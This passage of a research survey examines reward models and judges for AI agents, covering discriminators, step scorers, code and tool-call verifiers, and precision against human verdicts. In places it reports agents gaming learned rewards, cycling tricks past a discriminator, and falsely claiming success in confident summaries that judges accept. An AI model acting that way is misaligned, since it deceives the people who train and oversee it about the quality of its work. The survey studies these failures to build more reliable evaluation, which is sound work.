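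Fanconi and colleagues relabel in the other direction, moving an agent's attempt to the positives if its final answer agrees with the expert's. They also add corrupted expert solutions to the negatives. Both classes then contain agent-written and expert-written text, so authorship is a poor guide to the label. Their method beat imitation in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, although they counted the best of three reward versions for each. The reward models also improved selection among answers from a separately trained model in all 18 combinations they tried, so they were useful beyond the agent they were trained against.

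Comparing an answer to a mathematics question with the expert's answer amounts to checking it against a stored reference. Agreement with the expert is harder to establish for agent tasks. In a shopping task, for example, two different purchases can both meet the request.

Keeping old attempts among the negatives addresses a different problem. When Cai and colleagues trained without them, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator no longer detected it. The discriminator's training reward swung widely, and it eventually labeled every comparison a tie. They now draw half of the discriminator's examples from past attempts. Because the agent was weaker then, old attempts also contain more real failures, which lowers the share of wrong labels but doesn't correct them.

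RARO's discriminator compares the agent's answer with the expert's answer to the same question and may declare a tie. It earns 1 for picking the expert, 0 for picking the agent and, on mathematics, 0.55 for a tie. A tie is therefore the better choice whenever it is less than 55% sure, and the policy receives a steady 0.6 instead of the result of a coin toss. On a mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

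| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Without the tie option | 38.6% |
| Without comparing pairs | 36.9% |
| Without old attempts | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the benefit of old attempts is fairly clear, but the benefit of the tie option is less clear. Imitation scored 35.7%, and reinforcement learning with a checker scored 50.9%. Training was less stable on poetry, where rewards swung up and down. Cai and colleagues suggest that this could be because there are many valid ways to write a poem, a difficulty that open-ended agent tasks share.

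Regularization has the least direct support. Choudhury penalizes departures from the previous policy to keep the agent near behaviour that the reward model has seen, but the paper doesn't test InversePRM without the penalty. AgentPRM uses the same penalty, and in one run the agent still learned to exploit the reward. Regularization also doesn't correct wrong labels and only limits how much they can change the policy in one round.

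### Agent-made failures and fixed ones

BabyAI also provides a direct comparison with failures made in advance. In the task below, the agent has to put one object next to another. The rewards in the last two rows were trained without any attempts by the agent.

| Negatives | 3,900 demonstrations | 31,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempts | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
| Agent's failed attempts only | 66.7% | 93.1% | 97.4% |
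| Agent's attempts, other instruction | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Demonstrations, other instruction | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| Demonstrations, other instruction or cut short | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Demonstrations paired with a different instruction were much better negatives than the agent's own attempts when data was scarce, but with all 250,000 demonstrations the agent's success rate fell to 53.1%. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited a discriminator that had not been trained on any agent behaviour, though it isn't obvious why this happened only with the largest set. Adding truncated demonstrations as negatives removed the problem. A fixed set of negatives can thus work as well as fresh attempts by the agent if it includes unfinished tasks, at least when every instruction combines a few colours, objects and positions.

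Real software allows many more mistakes, and the agent's own attempts include new ones as soon as it starts making them. But once the agent stops making an error, that error disappears from the negative examples unless training keeps old attempts. A fixed set of failures covers the same errors throughout training.

Fixed failures also take less work to maintain, since one set can train a reward model that scores any number of agents. The adversarial method needs fresh attempts in every round. Reinforcement learning produces those anyway, so the added computation can be modest. RARO's training steps took 15% to 32% longer than steps with a checker, although it also needed more of them. For filtering or best-of-N selection, the attempts would be extra work, and on a real shopping site each one could place an order. Switching to a different agent would also require new attempts, because the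 old negatives show only the previous agent's mistakes.

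## Scoring single steps as well as whole trajectories

When an agent fails a 50-step task because of one wrong click, an outcome reward of 0 leads a training method such as GRPO to make all 50 actions less likely, including the 49 that were fine. Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel because the good actions also appear in successes, but attempts in live software are slow and expensive. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) points out that an agent may also complete a task despite many redundant steps, and an outcome reward encourages those steps too.

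A final score can also come too late when an action can't be undone. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a non-refundable plane ticket. The agent can't make eight bookings and keep the best, so the action has to be scored before the agent performs it. InversePRM learns a reward for each step but has to run the agent in a working environment to do so, while other step-scoring models learn from stored demonstrations.

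### What a step score measures

A step score can mean that an action was correct, that it brought the task closer to completion, or that the task will probably succeed from this point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, rewards a step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct, given the steps before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the probability that the steps so far lead to a correct final answer. *TGPO* (2025), a method for training web agents, measures progress:

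progress = shortest possible path / (steps taken + fewest steps still needed)

Whether an action is correct, how much progress the agent has made, and how likely it is to succeed can disagree. Suppose the shortest way to buy the speakers takes five actions. After two good actions, three remain, so progress is 5 / (2 + 3) = 1. The agent then opens the 20-watt listing and now needs four more actions, so progress falls to 5 / (3 + 4) = 0.71. Going back is now the correct action, yet progress stays at 5 / (4 + 3) = 0.71. The probability of success depends on the agent, since a strong one would nearly always recover from the wrong listing and a weak one might buy from it.

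Estimating that probability means trying several continuations from each step, as UI-Genie does. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this unreliable, and infeasible for long tasks. Labeling steps from demonstrations takes less computation. On each recorded screen, the expert's action counts as right and the other actions that models propose count as wrong. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter, two step-scoring models for websites, start from this assumption.

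### Web-Shepherd's checklists

Web-Shepherd's demonstrations cover 851 tasks on 50 websites, after Kim and colleagues discarded 15% of what their annotators produced. Easy tasks have a median of about 5 steps and hard ones about 20. For each of 9,473 expert actions, several language models proposed alternatives, and the team kept up to five that it judged wrong, giving 30,960 rejected actions in total. The paper reports 40,000 preference pairs, which matches the total of expert and rejected actions, but pairing each rejected action with the expert's gives about 31,000.

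GPT-4o read each instruction and its demonstration and wrote a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. The items are deliberately coarse. Two separate filter settings become "filtering", so that the order of the clicks doesn't matter. Web-Shepherd learns to write such a checklist from the instruction alone. It then reads the page and a proposed action, writes feedback, and marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With *L* items, the score is

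r = (1/L) × Σ [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

averaged over five sampled responses.

For the speakers, the items might be to find soundbar speakers, choose a pair with the right specifications, check the price, and buy. Suppose the agent has finished the first item. If it proposes opening the 6-watt listing, and the model gives the second item a 20% chance of "Yes" and 80% of "In Progress", the score is (1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.40. If it proposes the 20-watt listing, and the model gives the second item only a 20% chance of "In Progress", the score is (1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.28. The finished item adds 0.25 to both scores. A bad click late in a task can score higher than a good click early on, so scores are best compared between actions proposed on the same screen.

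This kind of progress score can undervalue actions that only gather information. One of the model's three most frequent errors was misjudging an action's consequences. For example, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent needed.

Kim's team also used the pairwise loss to train a version on the same data. It did worse, especially on unseen websites, apparently because it made little use of the checklist. The pairwise loss did better in ARMAP's experiments, but it was compared with a classifier that produced a single number, not with a model that writes out its assessment item by item.

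The team's benchmark has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step includes the expert's action and four rejected ones, so random guessing would pick the expert's action 20% of the time. The table shows how often a model scored the expert's action highest, using either a reference checklist or one it wrote itself. The training websites came from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks.

| Source of the steps | GPT-4o, reference checklist | Web-Shepherd 8B, reference checklist | Web-Shepherd 8B, own checklist |
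|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 46.5% | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 52.0% | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 51.3% | 85.9% | 76.7% |
| WebArena | 53.6% | 95.7% | 94.2% |

Training clearly helped, but the test favors the trained model. The test's rejected actions passed through the same filter as the training data, and some came from the same models. Accuracy per step also overstates how reliable the model is over a whole task. In new domains, using its own checklist, the model ranked the expert's action first at every step in only 43.8% of tasks. The paper's headline figure of 85% uses this stricter measure on WebArena, with a reference checklist, and covers only 20 tasks.

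### WebArbiter's principles

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares proposed actions in pairs, without the checklist or the score. Its model reads the instruction, the page as text, the history, and two proposed actions with the agent's reasoning for each. It summarizes the current state, writes weighted principles for this decision, compares the actions against them, and picks the better one. Choosing among five actions takes several comparisons.

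Training uses about 30,000 pairs from Web-Shepherd's collection and has two stages. In the first, the smaller model learns to reproduce principles and reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote for 10,000 of the pairs. In the second, reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs gives the model a reward of +1 if its verdict agrees with the demonstration-based label and −1 if it doesn't.

WebArbiter tests its model on WebPRMBench, its own set of 1,150 steps with one correct and four rejected actions each. The 7-billion-parameter version ranked the correct action above all four others 74.6% of the time on average across four environments, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5 as a prompted judge and 43.3% for Web-Shepherd. Without Mind2Web, the environment that supplied the training data, its lead over GPT-5 shrinks to about three points (69.6% to 66.5%), which is still a good result against a much larger model.

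Writing down principles doesn't guarantee that the model applies them. In one case from GitLab, a site for managing software projects, an agent had to open a to-do list and could click the link or hover over it. WebArbiter gave "correctness and safety" the most weight and chose hovering, which did nothing. In another case, the agent described its action as choosing "Set status" but gave the wrong element number. WebArbiter accepted the action even though its principles included correct element references. It relied on the agent's description, much as trajectory judges rely on an agent's claim to have finished.

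### Do checklists fail when the layout changes?

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklists work as fixed templates, which break when a page's layout or the meaning of its elements changes. Web-Shepherd's results on their benchmark do drop sharply outside Mind2Web. So do those of several models without checklists, which the team trained to test parts of its own method:

| Model | Mind2Web | Mean of the other three environments |
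|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 33.1% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| The same, reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| The same, reinforcement learning with principles | 88.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, o3's reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 42.1% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 69.6% |

Web-Shepherd loses about 41 points. Two models that never used a checklist lose 50 and 52, and end up below the untrained model. The more likely cause is that models trained on Mind2Web pairs learn habits that don't transfer, with or without a checklist. The table does support using principles, which improved results on the other environments in both comparisons where the rest of the training stayed the same.

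Layout also doesn't easily explain Web-Shepherd's two results on WebArena, since both sets of steps come from WebArena's websites. Web-Shepherd picked the right action 94% of the time on the 69 steps from its developers, using its own checklists, and 44% of the time on the 201 steps in WebPRMBench. The two sets differ in where the actions came from. Kim's team recorded its own demonstrations for the first set, while for WebPRMBench, Zhang's team shortened successful agent trajectories and drew the rejected actions from a wider range of models.

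The objection is partly right. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes invents checklist items, such as using a filter that the website doesn't have. Bad checklists lower its score by roughly 2 points on new tasks, 4 on new websites and 9 in new domains, judging by the gap between its results with reference checklists and with its own. That is a weakness on unfamiliar sites, but it is far smaller than 41 points. The examples from Zhang's team point to a different problem, which is that one goal can have several routes. When judging how to create a milestone in GitLab, Web-Shepherd rated a conventional detour through "Project information" higher than the direct route through the "Issues" menu.

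A low score on WebPRMBench may not mean that a reward model guides agents poorly, either. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Web-Shepherd guided agents' searches slightly better than a newer model trained on 10,000 of WebArbiter's pairs, even though the newer model was about twice as accurate on the benchmark's steps.

### Valid actions that the expert didn't take

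Labels taken from demonstrations penalize valid alternatives to the expert's action, as UI-Genie's matching rule does. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives the example of a screen where the expert's action and one alternative are valid and a third action is not. An agent that splits its choices evenly between the two valid actions is always right, but matching against the demonstration gives it only 0.5. An agent that takes the expert's action 60% of the time and the invalid one 40% of the time gets 0.6.

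Kim and colleagues used rules for each type of action to try to remove valid alternatives from the rejected actions. For example, an agent that types directly into a search box isn't wrong just because the expert clicked the box first. They acknowledge that the rules can't catch every case. They also checked the rejected actions by hand for the benchmark, but not for the training set.

Many errors remain. Peng and colleagues examined 100 random pairs from WebArbiter's training data and found that the rejected action was a valid alternative in 30 of them. WebArbiter reuses the data collected for Web-Shepherd, so Web-Shepherd was probably trained on many of the same errors. Zhang's team reviewed the rejected actions in WebPRMBench by hand, so the test should contain fewer of these errors than the training data.

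Peng's team creates negative examples from the same demonstrations. For each website, it builds a graph that connects two elements if one contains the other or if people used them in succession. The team then picks a wrong action from the elements on the page, such as the link to the 1984 film *Dune* when the user wants the 2021 one, or the search button before anyone has typed a query. To avoid penalizing another valid route, the rule for picking similar-looking elements skips any within four links of the right one in the graph. A large model judges each pair five times, and the team discards the pair if the model contradicts the label every time.

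The filter removed a pair only when all five of the model's judgments contradicted its label, so a pair with four contradictions stayed in. It removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. In a manual check of the finished data, 12 of 100 rejected actions were still valid. At that rate, about 1,200 mislabeled pairs remain, which means the filter caught at most about one in eight.

Peng and colleagues found a second fault in WebArbiter's pairs. Only 24% contain two actions of the same type that both point to real elements on the page. In many of the others, a model can pick the right action without understanding the task, for example because the rejected action refers to an element that doesn't exist. In their own data, the share is 75%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these data picked the right action from five options 51.3% of the time in unseen environments, compared with 43.5% when trained on WebArbiter's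 pairs. They attribute the gain to the closer contrasts. But training on just as many close contrasts, chosen without the graph, gave only 42.0%, so which wrong element the model has to reject seems to matter more than the number of close contrasts.

Wu's team creates wrong actions by inserting specific errors into demonstrations rather than sampling alternatives. The errors are typing before clicking the text field, repeating a click, stopping early, continuing after the task is done, and clicking a different element. This produced about 150,000 wrong actions alongside 160,000 correct ones. Most of the labels follow from how the error was made, but clicking a different element can sometimes lead to the same page, so some actions labeled wrong may be right. The team also scores each action separately, because a model that compares two actions has to prefer one even when both are useless.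 For the test set, people labeled 738 proposed actions by hand, since several could be right on one screen.

Another option is to collect more than one right answer. *LiteGUI* (2026) scores a proposed action by its closest match in a set of valid actions, which works only to the extent that the set is complete. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference action and has a vision-language model judge whether each proposed action advances the task. Agents trained on these judgments completed about 37% of tasks on a web benchmark, compared with 34.7% for agents rewarded for matching a recorded action on the same screens. The difference is small, but the comparison used only screens from successful attempts, which favoured matching.

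### Finding the wrong step in a real attempt

Choosing the best of five actions is easier than deciding whether one action was a mistake, because one of the five is right and the model can pick the highest-scoring action without a threshold. CUAStepBench, a human-labeled test set that Wan and colleagues built from cases chosen to be hard, tests the harder task. It contains 5,634 executed steps, of which only about 500 are errors.

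| Judge | Precision on errors | Recall on errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with large models | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge, trained 9B model | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL 8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5 |

The best F1 in the published results is 45.7. If there were 500 wrong steps, that judge would find about 215 of them and also flag about 225 correct steps as wrong. Flagging every step would give an F1 of about 16, slightly higher than that of OS-Themis, a judge made up of several cooperating agents. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't normally judge single steps, so Wan's team gave them SeekJudge's prompt, which may not suit them.

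SeekJudge's much higher F1 on whole trajectories isn't directly comparable with step-level F1, because so few steps contain errors. Wan and colleagues report no human score for the step labels, so some of the difficulty may come from steps that people would also disagree about. Their comparison doesn't include Web-Shepherd or WebArbiter, and neither model's own benchmark measures how well the model finds errors when most steps are correct.

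## Judging code and tool-use trajectories without running tests

Researchers can check a software engineering agent's code by running it. In a typical task, the agent receives a bug report from a GitHub project, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch. Researchers then run tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it. They can use the results to label any number of attempts as successes or failures. A reward model trained on these labels can then score work on tasks that have no tests.

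Reward models for code learn from many trajectories whose outcomes have been checked, including real failures. This is easier than learning from demonstrations alone, where success is assumed and failures have to be invented. These models therefore show how well a model can judge trajectories when it has checked outcomes to learn from.

Writing new tests for each task cannot fully replace a reward model. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write such tests. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, and a few passed incorrect patches while failing correct ones. Tests from real projects also have faults. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note that some are overly specific or unrelated to the reported bug, so the training labels contain errors.

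### SWE-Critix

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) started with 258,000 attempts at 51,000 issues (bug reports and similar requests) from 1,655 code repositories. A single agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B made all the attempts, and 155,000 of them passed the tests. Hu and Chong dropped attempts that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch, and set aside 20% of the issues for evaluation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the rest in two stages.

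The supervised stage used 10,390 trajectories, one success and one failure for each issue. GPT-5.5 compared the two attempts and wrote an analysis of each, covering what the agent did, what mistakes it made and what decided the outcome. The smaller model learned to write this kind of analysis and give a verdict after seeing only one trajectory. In the reinforcement learning stage, it judged about 109,000 more trajectories and received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the test results and −1 otherwise.

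The test set contains 43,445 trajectories, of which 66% are successes:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes recognized | Failures recognized | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 66% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Untrained model | 57% | 85% | 0.3% | 66% |
| After the supervised stage | 66% | 67% | 62% | 78% |
| After the reinforcement stage | 78% | 85% | 64% | 82% |

The untrained model accepted 37,091 trajectories and rejected only 68. Many of its other responses contained no readable verdict, so its accuracy was lower than if it had accepted every trajectory. The supervised stage taught the model to reject failures, but it also rejected a third of the successes. After the reinforcement stage, the model accepted most of those successes but was barely better at detecting failures.

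Used to filter training data, the final model would cut the share of failures from 34% to 18% while discarding 15% of the successes. This is useful, but more than a third of the failures would remain. A model trained only on demonstrations and invented failures would probably miss more of them, since it would have less to learn from.

Accuracy also depended on the source of the tasks. The final model was right on 82% of trajectories for SWE-Smith issues but only 62% for R2E-Gym issues, where accepting every trajectory would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too little training data. They held out individual issues rather than agents or whole repositories, so the test mostly measures how well the model judges a familiar agent in familiar projects.

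### Equally good at choosing, unequal in training

Hu and Chong have not yet used their model as a reward for training agents. Shum and colleagues have used theirs this way, and found that a reward model's success at choosing among attempts is a poor predictor of its success in reinforcement learning.

Their reward models read the whole trajectory and the patch, then predict the word YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

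r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Two early versions of the reward model, A and B, were almost equally good at picking the best of an agent's attempts, raising its success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when Shum and colleagues used each version's scores to train an agent, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose GRPO trains an agent on four attempts at one issue, measuring each score against the group's average:

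| Attempt | Steady scorer | Resulting reward | Erratic scorer | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both scorers select the same correct attempt, because selection depends only on the top score. Reinforcement learning uses all the scores, so training with the erratic scorer makes the other correct attempt less likely and one of the wrong attempts more likely.

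Shum and colleagues therefore add two measures. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is calibration error, which measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, attempts it scores 0.9 succeed 90% of the time. They sort the scores into ten bins and average the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of attempts. A's error was about a third of B's.

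A calibrated score does not always give the same average training update as the true outcome, although they argue that it does. If an agent succeeds half the time, a model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but teaches the agent nothing. Conversely, adding 0.2 to every score would spoil the calibration without changing any reward in the table above. AUC is also an imperfect guide, because they compute it over attempts at 500 different tasks, so a model can raise it by predicting which tasks are hard. This kind of training most needs the right order and spacing of scores within each task.

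The experiment doesn't show which of B's weaknesses caused the collapse. A's training data came from several agents and sources, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one source and another developer's model, with four failures for every success. The ratio alone can account for much of the poor calibration. In a separate comparison, changing the ratio from two successes per failure to eight failures per success raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778.

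The final model, SWE-RM, learned from about 100,000 trajectories and can read 256,000 tokens. That length matters because a limit of 32,000 tokens, common in earlier models, left it able to score only 12.5% of the trajectories. Shum and colleagues then trained the same agent with four kinds of feedback and tested it on software tasks beyond their main benchmark:

| Feedback during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
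|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The second row matters most for tasks without tests. An agent trained on SWE-RM's scores alone did about as well as one trained on test results, although SWE-RM's own labels came from tests. Combining both worked best, reaching 54.8% on the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for tests alone. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the score can separate two attempts that both fail the tests. The reward model in the last row was trained on only 5,000 examples, so its result is more a warning about weak reward models in general than about calibration.

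### Medical data and tool calls

Agents also write code to use other tools. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) has agents query health records, perform clinical calculations and analyse biological data. The agent can request information, run code, install software and correct its errors. The label comes from comparing its output with a known answer.

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 2,939 trajectories from the agent it would judge and 2,742 from GPT-4.1-mini, which is stronger than the agent. The training data therefore included mistakes by both models. The agent solved 17.0% of the tasks with one attempt. When it made 16 attempts per task, at least one was correct on 45.0% of the tasks, and the attempt the verifier chose was correct on 41.7%.

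The verifier thus picked a correct attempt almost every time there was one. Jain and colleagues' software verifier missed correct attempts much more often. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one was correct on 64.4% of issues, but the verifier picked a correct one on only 42.8%. Medical queries may be easier to judge because a failed query often leaves an error message or an empty result in the record, while a wrong patch can run without an error. Xu and colleagues don't report how the verifier performs on their four external datasets, where the trained agents improved little.

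A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a flight search with a date and two airports. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to score a proposed call from the list of available functions and the conversation so far, without executing it. These models are therefore closer to those that score individual steps than to those that score finished work.

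The positive examples are the correct calls in public datasets. For the negatives, Agarwal and colleagues gave the same requests to 11 language models and, for each request, kept one answer that differed from the dataset's call. The errors are therefore ones that models really make, rather than correct calls corrupted by hand. The procedure produced 180,000 pairs, but it may label some valid calls as wrong, since any difference from the dataset's call counted as an error.

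The models that generated the errors had probably been trained on these public datasets. Agarwal and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings to keep the models from reciting the answers. This should also have made the reward model rely on each function's description instead of familiar names.

They used the pairwise loss with an extra penalty on

(R(x, y⁺) + R(x, y⁻))²

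where y⁺ is the correct call and y⁻ the wrong one. The penalty is smallest when the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would move towards 0.75 and −0.75, which keeps the difference but puts zero between them. This addresses the pairwise loss's lack of a common threshold, although Agarwal and colleagues report only comparisons between calls, not verdicts on single ones.

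On five benchmarks outside the training data, the smallest agent, with 0.6 billion parameters, made the right calls 39.5% of the time unaided. Choosing among 32 answers with the largest reward model raised this to 64.4%, slightly above an unaided agent with 32 billion parameters. Results on another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, were mixed:

| Agent | Single-turn, unaided | Single-turn, with ToolRM | Multi-turn, unaided | Multi-turn, with ToolRM |
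|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 88.9 | 92.2 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3 | 92.3 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| xLAM-2 8B | 84.3 | 87.7 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| xLAM-2 32B | 89.4 | 90.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

In multi-turn conversations, all four xLAM-2 agents that Agarwal and colleagues tested, which specialize in tool calls, did worse with the reward model than without it, although the paper calls the gains consistent across model families. Part of the loss may come from sampling, since the agents answered greedily when they ran without the reward model. Still, the reward model's skill with unfamiliar functions clearly carries over better to single requests than to long tasks.

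A separate family of reward models is also called ToolRM. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) train these models to reason in writing before judging, and report that the models make better pairwise judgments than Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

### The agent's summary and other cues

A patch's correctness depends only on the patch, but a judge can also use the trajectory that produced it. Jain and colleagues trained one version of their verifier on the patch and the full trajectory and another on the patch alone. Without the trajectory, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 68.0%, and the success rate of the chosen patches fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt that the verifier accepted, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent wrote "Great! The fix works" and listed its achievements.

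They conclude that the verifier relies on the agent's thoughts instead of the code. The example fits that reading, but the drop in accuracy has another possible cause. A trajectory also contains the output of programs the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence about the patch.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the summary's effect by having three prompted judges assess patches from 21 agents on 100 tasks, with and without the agent's final message. Adding the message changed the share of failed patches they accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, so it had no detectable harmful effect. The judges were general models that could see the patch. A verifier trained on thousands of trajectories could still learn to rely on confident summaries if these are more common in successful attempts.

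Summaries seem to matter more in customer service, where the agent's words are a larger part of the record. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that change bookings and issue refunds, and found that prompted judges rated trajectories with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete whatever the outcome. Advani also tested the judges with the closing message removed, and then with all of the agent's prose removed. None of the five judges exceeded an AUC of 0.65 in any version at separating false claims of success from true ones, where 0.5 is chance, so removing the misleading words did not make them good at checking what the tools had done.

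A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on known outcomes, reached 0.83 on unseen tasks. The records therefore contain usable signs of failure that the prompted judges miss. But the classifier learns which wording goes with failure, so an agent trained against it could learn to avoid that wording.

Even a judge that sees only the patch can mistake competent-looking code for correct code. In Li's main experiment, three judges read the issue and the patch from each of 35 agents. For a typical agent, they accepted between 40% and 66% of the failed patches, depending on the judge. On the same tasks, the rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. The experiment compared different agents rather than following one agent as it learned, but if the same pattern holds during reinforcement learning, a fixed reward model will accept a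 larger share of the agent's failures as the agent improves.

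## Checking the reward model against human verdicts

Researchers measure how often a reward model is wrong by collecting runs from several agents, having people decide which runs succeeded, and comparing the model's verdicts with theirs. They use several agents because a reward model can be accurate about one and badly wrong about another. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge four agents on the same WebArena tasks. GPT-4o's verdicts put one agent's success rate at 27.6%, fairly close to the experts' 22.4%, but put another's at 52.6%, when the experts found 33.3%.

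Careful labeling is slow. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 trajectories, or about 47 minutes each. Their annotators looked at every screenshot and action and had to write down the reason for each verdict.

### Precision depends on how often agents succeed

Researchers should report precision and recall separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a useless filter. Let π be the share of attempts that succeed, *r* the share of successes that the reward model accepts (its recall), and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. Then

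precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a reward model accepts 85% of successes and 15% of failures. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it accepts 85 of those and 135 of the 900 failures. Only 85 of its 220 acceptances are right, which is 39%. The same model looks much better when agents succeed more often:

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Failures accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
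|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% | 85% |
| 30% | 255 | 105 | 71% | 85% |
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy is the same in every row. In the first row, a model that rejected everything would be more accurate, at 90%. The reward model would have to accept at most about 1% of the failures in that row to reach 90% precision while still accepting 85% of the successes.

Wang and colleagues report a real case of this in VeriCUA. Their prompted judge accepted 28% of failures on OSWorld and 25% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, but its precision was 68% on OSWorld and 43% on ScienceBoard. Precision was lower on ScienceBoard mainly because fewer attempts succeeded there (about 24% against 44%, calculated from the published rates), though the judge also recognized a smaller share of the successes.

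Weak agents often have low success rates. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses customer-service attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model that succeeded about 15% of the time. At a 15% success rate, exactly half of the attempts accepted by the reward model in the example would be real successes.

### Four test sets

| Test set | Attempts | Software | Successes | Selection |
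|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 | Websites | 27% | Nearly every attempt by four agents at 351 tasks |
| CUARewardBench | 272 | Ubuntu desktop | 51% | Tasks of medium difficulty, fewer than 25 steps |
| OSReward | 1,019 | Web, Android, Windows, Ubuntu | 43% | New tasks, without blocked or unclear attempts |
| CUAStepBench | 278 | 177 applications on five platforms | 52% | Attempts whose outcome was hard to determine |

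The success rate for AgentRewardBench covers its test portion of 1,106 attempts, and the one for CUAStepBench follows from its published scores.

Most of the judges in these tests are prompted models. Sun and colleagues explain that specialized reward models expect their own input formats, so they cannot be compared directly under one protocol. The results therefore show how hard the judging is but provide little evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations.

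For AgentRewardBench, six experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it could have caused side effects, and whether the agent went round in circles. Lù and colleagues compared the benchmarks' own checkers and twelve judges with the experts' verdicts on success. These are the checkers and four of the judges:

| Source of the verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
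| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judging method | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision. GPT-4o accepted about 13% of failed attempts, much like the reward model in the base-rate example. On a harder set of tasks, where only 10% of attempts succeed, GPT-4o's precision would fall to about 42%.

Success rates also explain much of the difference in precision between websites. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, where 58% of attempts succeeded, and 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where 29% did. If 58% of attempts had succeeded on VisualWebArena, GPT-4o's error rates there would have given a precision of about 85%.

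The checkers erred in the opposite direction, rejecting about 130 of the 295 successes, often over trivial differences. One WebArena checker required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. About 14% of the checkers' rejections were wrong, close to the 15.3% that Dong and colleagues found in their audit of failure verdicts.

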